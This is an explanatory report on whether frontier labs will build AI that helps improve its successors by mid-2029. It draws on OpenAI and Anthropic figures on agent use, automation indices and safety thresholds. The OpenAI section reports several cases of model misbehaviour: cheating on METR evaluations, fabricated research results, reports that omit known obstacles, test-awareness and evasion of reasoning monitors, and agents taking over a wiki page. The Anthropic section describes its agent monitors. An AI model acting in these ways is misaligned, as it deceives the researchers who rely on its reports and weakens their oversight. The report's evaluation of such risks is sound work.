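# Will OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI that helps improve its successors by mid-2029?

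## What the forecast says and what would fulfil it

In human-in-the-loop self-improvement, AI systems help with the research that produces their successors, while people set the goals and judge the results. The forecast is that OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) will build sequence models that do this by mid-2029. A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next piece of text. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on such models.

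The forecast allows about two and a half years. No dated first statement of it has been found, so the count starts in December 2026 and ends around June 2029. The most similar dated statement came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in an October 2025 livestream. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, he thought it plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. If the two and a half years were counted from that livestream, they would end in April 2028, more than a year earlier.

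The definition of improvement matters more. Models already write much of the laboratories' code, which satisfies the loosest reading of the forecast. It is harder to establish whether their help makes progress faster, or whether a model can carry a research project from question to result, and these questions require different evidence.

### Origin of the idea

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that, once started, would keep improving itself without human involvement. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Good reasoned that a machine intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce a smarter version, which would be better at rewriting itself, and so on in an "intelligence explosion".

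Working algorithms came later and were far more modest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, traces them to a 1987 framework by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a system generates modified descendants of itself and evaluates them. In the 1990s he and his colleagues added a procedure that undid a system's changes to itself when they failed to speed up its long-run reward. According to the survey, today's large models removed an old bottleneck because they can reason, act and describe changes to themselves in a single medium, natural language.

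In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", alignment being the work of making AI systems follow human intent. Jan Leike, who led the project with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would train a model to do alignment research, then have it work out how to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement and set a deadline of mid-2027. The project was about safety rather than capability, but as in the forecast, a model would do research that shaped later models.

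### From sequence model to agent

A laboratory usually begins with pretraining. The network receives a very large body of text and code, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

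where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. A network that does this well can continue a half-written program or a laboratory report, but nothing in the objective rewards it for finishing a job.

Reinforcement learning supplies that reward. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits software because automatic tests can score the attempts. Labs also train models directly on research tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper on its freely downloadable model gpt-oss, mentions that the model's main reinforcement learning already included software engineering problems and research challenges.

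The last ingredient is software around the model, often called a harness. It treats some of the model's output as commands, such as "open this file" or "run this test", carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates its next command from this longer input. A model that works through a task in this way is an agent. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title means "recursive self-improvement", lists what the harness may contain: instructions, rules for splitting up a task, tools, a memory of earlier work, and checks on whether the task is finished. Changing any of these can change what the agent achieves without changing the model's weights.

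An agent trained by reinforcement learning still has a sequence model at its core. At every step, its network computes probabilities for the next token from all the tokens before it, whether a person, a tool or the network itself supplied them. "Sequence model" describes that form of computation, which reinforcement learning leaves in place, even though the network now produces what earned a high score in training rather than estimating what text would naturally follow. An agent also contains much besides the network, so the forecast makes most sense as one about agents with sequence models at their core. The term covers more than one network design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a network architecture, and allows that a new architecture might one day replace it. A replacement that also predicted the next item would still be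 a sequence model. The forecast would miss on this point only if the laboratories used some other kind of system to build AI that helps improve its successors.

### One turn of the loop

In a simplified, invented example, a laboratory's current model, A, makes too many mistakes in long calculations. A researcher asks an agent that runs on A to find out why and to suggest changes to the training. The agent reads the failures and proposes five changes, including a filter that removes training examples whose worked solutions reach the right answer by wrong steps. The agent writes the code for all five.

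The laboratory has enough spare computing power for two tests, so the researchers pick two, partly on a hunch about which gains would carry over to a larger model. The agent launches the test runs on small models, restarts one that crashes, and reports that the filter cuts errors by a tenth while the other change has no effect. The researchers check that the gain does not come from a flaw in the test, repeat the run at a larger scale, and adopt the filter. The laboratory trains its next model, B, with the filter, and B replaces A inside the agent. If B is a better research assistant than A, the researchers have more capable help in the next round.

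The handover from A to B makes this a loop. If the agent had improved another company's logistics software, it would have done useful work without improving its own successor. Huxiu makes the same distinction, counting an improvement as self-improvement when it persists and the improved system takes part in the next round.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the lab's research in much the same order. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure for testing at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any stage can hold up the whole loop. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve is a small real example of AI helping to improve AI. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, it improves algorithms, including some for training the models it runs on.

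### The six phases of AI research

A claim that AI "does research" can refer to any part of that sequence. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides the work into more than sixty tasks under six headings. It is named after O\*NET, a United States database that divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its first task for computer research scientists is, roughly, to analyse problems and find solutions that involve hardware or software. The last column of the table shows where the invented case fits in Epoch AI's list.

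| Phase | What it covers | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing problems, continuing or dropping projects, allocating resources | Picking long calculations; choosing two tests out of five |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The five proposed changes |
| Build | Code and datasets | The filter and the filtered data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, service to users | Launching the tests; restarting the crashed one |
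| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Finding out whether the drop in errors is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The agent's report |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, nobody uses AI for the task, and at 1, the benefit is marginal. At 2, AI assists, while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, AI works with little or no human involvement. Levels 2 to 4 are human-in-the-loop work.

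The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and future systems may advance in ways that don't resemble a human researcher's daily work. Some tasks may disappear because agents that can pass information directly to one another don't need, for example, a memo of key takeaways. Another weakness is that a count of automated tasks gives each task the same weight. A laboratory could automate everything under Build and Run, which is most of the list, and still depend on a few people for every decision about direction.

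### Three readings and their tests

On the useful-work reading, the forecast holds if a model's output enters the research that produces a later model. A record that a laboratory used a model's code, data or experiments in that research is enough to show this. By that test, the forecast had come true before the forecast period began. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* points to work from 2022 in which models supervised the training of other models or generated data for it. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun says developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. All three laboratories now qualify. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, OpenAI describes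 agents as part of its researchers' daily work, and Google DeepMind has AlphaEvolve.

Under the speed-up reading, the help must also measurably quicken progress. Uplift and acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a laboratory's models improve than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. High uplift on one activity can produce little acceleration. Suppose that coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 60 + 4 = 64% of its former time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. If the remaining time is mostly waiting for computing power, even instantaneous coding would make the project no more than 1.7 times as fast.

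Progress can also accelerate without help from AI, because laboratories buy more chips and hire more people. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. This shows that progress has sped up, but not why. Counts of code and experiments have the same limitation. OpenAI says that its researchers run more experiments than ever, but also that its supply of computing power has grown.

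A laboratory could produce better evidence by randomly assigning similar research problems to teams with and without its newest model, giving them equal computing power, and seeing which teams find improvements that hold up at scale. Failing that, it could publish how much its models gain per unit of computing power and per researcher, before and after agents came into use. OpenAI's safety rules include a threshold that falls between the useful-work and speed-up readings. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. This threshold measures added labour, not how much faster the models would improve as a result.

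On the whole-project reading, a model takes a research question through design, experiment and analysis to a finding, with people supervising. In Epoch AI's terms, it would have to lead in every phase from Design onwards within a single connected project. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is close to this. The "research intern" that OpenAI declared finished in September 2026 does less. It works under human direction on tasks that have already been well defined, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

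Running without interruption is not enough to fulfil the forecast either. *AlphaLab* (2026) presents a system of agents that explores a dataset, builds its own evaluation by having one agent attack another's work, and runs experiments on a computing cluster, all without human involvement. But the paper also says that models still benefit from people who choose which problems matter, notice misguided lines of inquiry and supply judgement. AlphaLab works on optimisation problems, where a number shows whether one attempt beats the last, and many research questions have no such number.

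To settle the whole-project reading, a laboratory would have to publish a series of projects, including the failures, with the original request and every human intervention. Independent researchers would judge the findings, ideally without knowing which came from a model. One success would prove little, since the laboratory chooses what to announce. The record of interventions matters because "supervision" could mean anything from rewriting the plan every hour, which amounts to doing the research, to signing the final report, which involves almost no part in it. Taken strictly, the forecast also requires this of all three laboratories, so a success at OpenAI alone would fulfil only a third of it.

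### What falls outside the forecast

Full recursive self-improvement is a much stronger claim. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. But some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for the autonomous case, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean no more than the useful-work reading.

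Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls; AI development becomes largely automated while people continue to set directions and judge results; or AI systems build their successors themselves. The second matches the forecast, and Anthropic considers it the most likely on present evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, by the blogger akiranin, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% or higher chance that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. The forecast could still come true on all three readings even if Clark is wrong.

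Longer thinking at run time falls outside the loop for another reason. A model often gives a better answer when it uses more computing power on a problem, but its weights don't change, so it is no better at the next problem. Huxiu's first test of self-improvement is whether something carries over. A laboratory can easily bring the extra thinking into the loop, though, by training the next model on the better answers.

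Changes to a model's harness, the software around it, fall between longer thinking and building a successor. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), frontier models that outsiders can reach only through an interface proposed changes to their own harnesses, tested them and judged the results without help from any other model. Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose by 7.3 points on average, close to the 8.3 points that a much smaller model gained on the same test. These improvements persist, unlike those from longer thinking, but they don't produce a successor model. They bear on the forecast only when a laboratory uses the improved agent to work on a successor.

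Some writers use "self-improvement" in another sense, for a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google is exploring this (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). Such a model might make a better research assistant, but it could learn from its users every day without ever helping to design another model.

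### The case for keeping people in the loop

The forecast predicts that people will still direct the work, without addressing whether they should. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, argue that they should in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They propose "co-improvement", in which laboratories build AI to do research with people instead of AI that removes people from research as soon as possible.

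Weston and Foerster argue, in part, that people and AI models would reach the next large advance sooner by working together. Past large advances combined new data with new methods, such as the image collection ImageNet and the network AlexNet, and researchers hit many dead ends before each one. People and models are currently good at quite different things, so together they should find such combinations faster than either would alone. Laboratories could also train models for this collaboration. Models became good at coding because developers built benchmarks and training data for it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same approach to work for joint problem-finding, experimental design and error analysis.

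The other part concerns safety. An autonomous system with the goal of "solving AI" may pursue a version of that goal that leaves out human needs. If people take part in each step, they have a chance to notice this and steer the system.

The argument from speed looks weaker than the argument from safety. Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two approaches, and they themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Past some point, a human partner slows the search more than they improve it. Anthropic already reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, says that the dangers arise as human control over the loop weakens, but that heavy oversight may limit how far the process can scale. The argument from safety holds even if people are slow, because it depends on whether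 they understand what they approve. But it becomes harder to act on as models improve, because a laboratory that keeps its reviewers loses more speed relative to a rival that does not.

Weston and Foerster think the frontier laboratories are plainly aiming for AI that improves itself. OpenAI is more guarded, saying that it wants an automated researcher under human supervision and does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. The forecast would be fulfilled even if people are still directing the research in mid-2029, whether because the models cannot manage without them or because the laboratories decided to keep them.

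## OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set targets of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it said the intern was finished. Ten weeks later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly released model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement under its own safety rules. Both announcements rest almost entirely on OpenAI's own measurements.

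### From intern to researcher

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the plan to MIT Technology Review in March 2026. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the project had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. The 2028 system would be a complete researcher made of many agents. When OpenAI first announced the targets, Pachocki said the 2028 system would be able to deliver larger research projects autonomously.

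By September 2026 the expected length of the intern's tasks had not changed, but OpenAI described the intern as less independent. Heaven's article calls the intern "autonomous", whereas OpenAI now defines it as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks. OpenAI also describes the 2028 researcher as working under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. The newer wording is easier to satisfy and closer to the forecast, in which people direct the work throughout.

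According to Heaven, OpenAI plans to reach the target by combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki also named two other means, better algorithms and letting a model use far more computing power on a single problem. He told Heaven that he envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that keep working coherently for as long as the job requires.

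On this account, moving from intern to researcher mostly requires agents that can work for weeks without losing track of the project, and that can divide the work among themselves and combine the results. A system could do all of that and still choose poor research questions. OpenAI's plan for 2028 therefore also depends on the system's research judgement, unless the people supervising it keep choosing the questions.

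### Models that worked on models

OpenAI was crediting its models with a part in their own development well before it declared the intern finished. In February 2026 it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results. This was useful work, mostly in Epoch AI's Run and Analyse phases. It would be fairer to say that the model helped to finish itself, because people had designed it and started its training before there was an early version to help them.

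A second case followed in mid-2026 with the GPT-5.6 family, which includes the flagship Sol and the small, fast Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* covers OpenAI's claim that Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the stage after pretraining that prepares a model for use. Given a short and rather vague prompt, Sol found the training configurations, selected the chips and ran the script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later said there were limits to what Sol had come up with itself. Sol did work that an engineer would otherwise have done, which is different from inventing a training method. Luna is also a smaller model in the same family as Sol rather than its successor.

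OpenAI reported at the same time that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on a new internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement. Since the benchmark is internal, outsiders can't easily tell how much that gain would help in a working laboratory.

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026, matches the forecast more closely because older models helped to produce a stronger one. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*, a Ukrainian news article, reports that OpenAI vice-president Aidan Clark described how the company used earlier models to oversee Astra's training. Clark's statement doesn't establish how much worse or slower the training would have been without the earlier models.

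### What OpenAI's researchers do with agents

The September post contains the most detailed figures that OpenAI has published on its own research. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. In these figures, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

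The software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted the chart of the median researcher's spending and remarked that agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as they had for pretty much everyone else. A steep rise in use is therefore not in itself a sign that AI research is being automated, because programmers in many fields could show a similar rise. However, OpenAI says that use is growing faster among its researchers than among its other teams.

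The most widely repeated figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI added up the time agents spent running across the research organisation, divided it into eight-hour days, and compared the total with the number of human workdays. The agents' total was lower than the human total until June 2026. Jungco (2026) cautions in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* against reading the figure as three additional researchers for each person. It counts only running time, so ten hours spent on a failed approach raise it as much as ten hours spent on a successful experiment. Since 3.1 eight-hour days are 24.8 hours, the organisation would reach about the same ratio if each researcher kept one agent running day and night.

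OpenAI also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once. Its count includes subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of a task. A researcher who gives one instruction may therefore be counted as running several agents.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and the number was at its highest so far in August 2026. It rose as OpenAI adopted Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI's computing power also grew, which could have raised the number even without agents. More experiments also don't necessarily mean more discoveries. If agents make it easy to launch a test, researchers may test ideas that they would previously have rejected after some thought.

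Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that those questions moved to. Staff say agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. This evidence is anecdotal, but it has an advantage over the spending figures, because people who still needed help would have had a reason to keep asking for it.

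To see what kinds of work the agents do, OpenAI sorted their output tokens by Epoch AI's six phases. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning stayed a very small share of the total.

The small share of tokens used for planning is only weak evidence that people still choose the direction. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for a project takes many thousands of tokens, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents made all the important decisions. OpenAI gives better evidence by stating directly that its staff still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to enlarge, halt or release a system.

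### How OpenAI counted success

OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It used another AI agent to classify the sessions. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and calculated a success rate for each group. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, as well as any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. OpenAI says success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty.

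The method uses real tasks that researchers chose because they wanted the results, so it avoids the artificiality of a benchmark. But changes in which tasks they choose can distort the trend. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more suitable tasks and write clearer instructions, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. They may also become more ambitious and hand over harder work, which would hide a real improvement. Grouping the tasks by estimated human time only partly corrects for this, because two tasks that take a person six hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

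Leaving out uncertain outcomes also means that the success rates best describe the parts of research that are easier to check. Researchers can tell fairly easily whether an agent fixed a crashed run, but they may not know for months whether it drew the right conclusion from an ambiguous experiment. The work that is easier to check is also the work laboratories can most easily train models to do.

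In the last six months that OpenAI examined, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI notes that more complex tasks need more steering. The count doesn't distinguish small corrections from ideas that rescued the project, but it does rule out an intern that usually completes a day's work without human intervention.

### What "intern reached" establishes

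Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal according to its own metrics. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. Fortune also reported that, days before the post, evidence had emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, which OpenAI had failed to disclose. The incident is a reason to want outside confirmation of what the company reports about itself, although it has no bearing on whether the agents can do research.

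In OpenAI's favour, it set the standard before seeing the results. Six months earlier, Heaven had published the description of an intern that handles tasks lasting a few days. The September definition is also modest enough that the claim is probably true. OpenAI says that the system "can" carry out such tasks, not how often it does, and an intern that works under direction may need correction and still meet the definition.

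The evidence is thinner for longer tasks. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes work that takes a skilled researcher a few days, but the intervention rate it highlights covers tasks of at most one working day. OpenAI also doesn't specify, in the main text of the post, a test or success rate that a system must reach to count as an intern. Useful measures would include how often the system finishes a three-day assignment and how much of a supervisor's time it takes.

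The post establishes even less about the speed of research. OpenAI says that code is easy to count, but that its relation to research progress is uncertain. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also says the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as fast as its measures of agent use. Still, it reports a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. That impression deserves some weight because the staff see the work every day, but they also build the agents and have no comparison group working without them.

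### The thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a different scale, which sets out when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards. It covers AI self-improvement, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Its second version, from April 2025, sets the High threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", the standard of added labour already described.

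The Critical threshold is full recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model meets the threshold if it is a research-scientist agent that surpasses people, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework's example is making the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, in four weeks.

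These thresholds are far apart. If AI doubled OpenAI's rate of progress, that would satisfy the speed-up reading of the forecast, but the model would fall far short of the Critical threshold for pace. A model could be rated High whether it sped up progress greatly or hardly at all.

OpenAI has changed the evidence it uses to apply the framework. In December 2025, its system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model) listed four evaluations for self-improvement: OpenAI PRs, based on code changes its employees had made; MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions; PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published research; and OPQA, a set of questions about problems that had delayed OpenAI's projects. Only MLE-Bench, in a revised form, is among the five evaluations for GPT-6.2. This makes it hard to track progress toward High with a single series of scores.

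In June 2026, OpenAI reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. METR tested one of them, Sol, before its release and concluded that it did not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach Critical (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). But METR could not obtain a reliable time horizon, because it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated. Sol's horizon at a 50% success rate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted the same attempts as successes. OpenAI also acknowledged cases in which Sol fabricated research results. A research assistant that does this can waste more of its supervisor's time than it saves, even if most of its work is sound.

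### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It covers the flagship model, Astra, and the cheaper Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

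Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the card's descriptions of the five evaluations behind the decision. OpenAI classifies the first two in the table as "Initial Stage" and the rest as "Secondary Stage". The last column relates each evaluation to Epoch AI's phases.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Nearest phase of research |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Analyse |
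| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program, or kernel, that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output | Build |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy | Design, Build, Run |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained language model on a given task through further training, within a fixed budget of time and computing power | Design, Build, Run |
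| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a model on competition data, for comparison with reference solutions on examples held back from it | Design, Build, Run |

The NanoGPT evaluation is the most relevant to the forecast because the model has to make another language model's training more efficient. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on it a huge jump. According to an unconfirmed secondhand account, Astra cut training time by 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, which would make training about 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast. Speedups like these would show real research skill, but gains on a small model don't always carry over to full scale. Programmers have also competed publicly on nearly the same problem since 2024, so the models may have seen some of the best tricks during their own training.

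OpenAI supplies the problem in all five evaluations, and in most of them a measurement shows whether the model has made progress. None tests whether a model can judge which problem is worth a month of a laboratory's computing power. The evaluations also test what the model can do alone, while the High threshold concerns how much more every OpenAI researcher can get done with it. OpenAI therefore has to use judgement to get from the scores to the rating. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves, but are good enough in combination with OpenAI's experience of using the models internally.

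The rating deserves more trust than the intern announcement in one respect. OpenAI was reporting that it had kept a promise when it declared the intern finished, whereas rating Astra High put the model in a category that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has said that its safety requirements slow its releases, so if it wanted an easy launch, it had a reason to rate Astra just below High. But a High rating also advertises a powerful product, which gave OpenAI some incentive to assign it.

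Astra and Sol differ less on other measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. According to thezvi, the gap is also very small on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. So the ability that separates them under the framework is apparently narrower than coding or general capability. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model for technical and other work, so much of the everyday help they get from AI comes from a model below the High threshold.

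Some of the card's findings concern whether people can supervise such a model. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says a model doing research might alter an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or give a misleading account of an experiment. Such work could look ordinary and pass human review, then compromise the research and safety measures that OpenAI relies on for later models.

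In human-in-the-loop research, people often make decisions based on a report the agent wrote. If the report leaves out that half the runs crashed, the researcher may scale up a method that doesn't work, believing the decision was informed. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and that it has paused training or held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

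### Which readings OpenAI has met

OpenAI has met the useful-work reading of the question. Its models helped debug and oversee the training of later models, and its researchers now use agents every day for code, experiments and technical support. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but it covers so many separate activities that the basic claim is hard to doubt.

OpenAI has not shown that it meets the speed-up reading. More experiments, longer agent runtimes and a High rating would be expected if AI were speeding up OpenAI's progress, but also if agents were adding a lot of labour while computing power or human decisions limited the pace. The September figures can't show which is happening, and OpenAI does not claim that they can.

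An AI that can carry out a whole research project is still a target for OpenAI. Its AI intern takes on tasks that people have already defined, and people still steer it through many tasks that take less than a day. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. That is about fifteen months before the forecast period ends, so OpenAI could finish a year late and still be in time.

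## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind are building and reporting

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In November it told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, based on models it had not yet released. Google DeepMind's clearest figure is much narrower, a 1% cut in Gemini's training time from its AlphaEvolve system.

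### The automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic released figures about its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people can oversee the agents involved, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic measures the share of research done by AI with its R&D Automation Index, a prototype it plans to update regularly.

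The index uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, where level 4 means Claude "leads" and a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, which leaves at least 64% at level 3, where Claude collaborates under close direction. Anthropic found that none of the research areas it measured were at level 5, where AI would need no person in the loop.

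Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two of the company's caveats, that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate work done by AI is risky. Written records are also biased, since a researcher may post that Claude finished an analysis overnight and never mention the hour spent correcting it. Outside raters could test for this by scoring a sample of the same records. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'.

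The index can also rise without people handing over any of their existing work. Suppose Anthropic's research in February came to 100 units, of which Claude led one. If Claude then led another 34 units that nobody would otherwise have done, it would be leading 35 out of 134, or 26%. Some of the increase probably came about this way, because Anthropic describes staff using Claude for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Fixes like these make Claude more reliable for customers but contribute little to its successor.

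Even so, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the rating. The rise is also consistent with OpenAI's finding that people still intervened in most of its agents' longer successful tasks, because level 4 allows for corrections by a supervisor.

### How closely people watch the agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were at any one time doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and, according to Mint, blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A low rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most harmful actions, and the rate doesn't measure that.

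A second monitor reads transcripts after the work is done. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so the agents must produce about 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this monitor. Researchers also read the output of agents they started themselves, but nobody can follow 30,000 agents step by step. People at Anthropic set the research goals and judge the results, and they rely on other AI systems to monitor the work in between.

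In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. Within AI-driven research, safety work's share of computing power was about 12%. Anthropic considers both estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

### Claude's share of the code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. In May 2026 the share was more than 80%, counting only lines that entered production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. That figure probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

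Anthropic says its staff don't fully agree on the quality of this code, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A separate Claude model judged success, so this figure has the same main weakness as the automation index.

Claude's debugging can contribute to the development of later models. In one case, a routine upgrade caused tens of thousands of training jobs to crash. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

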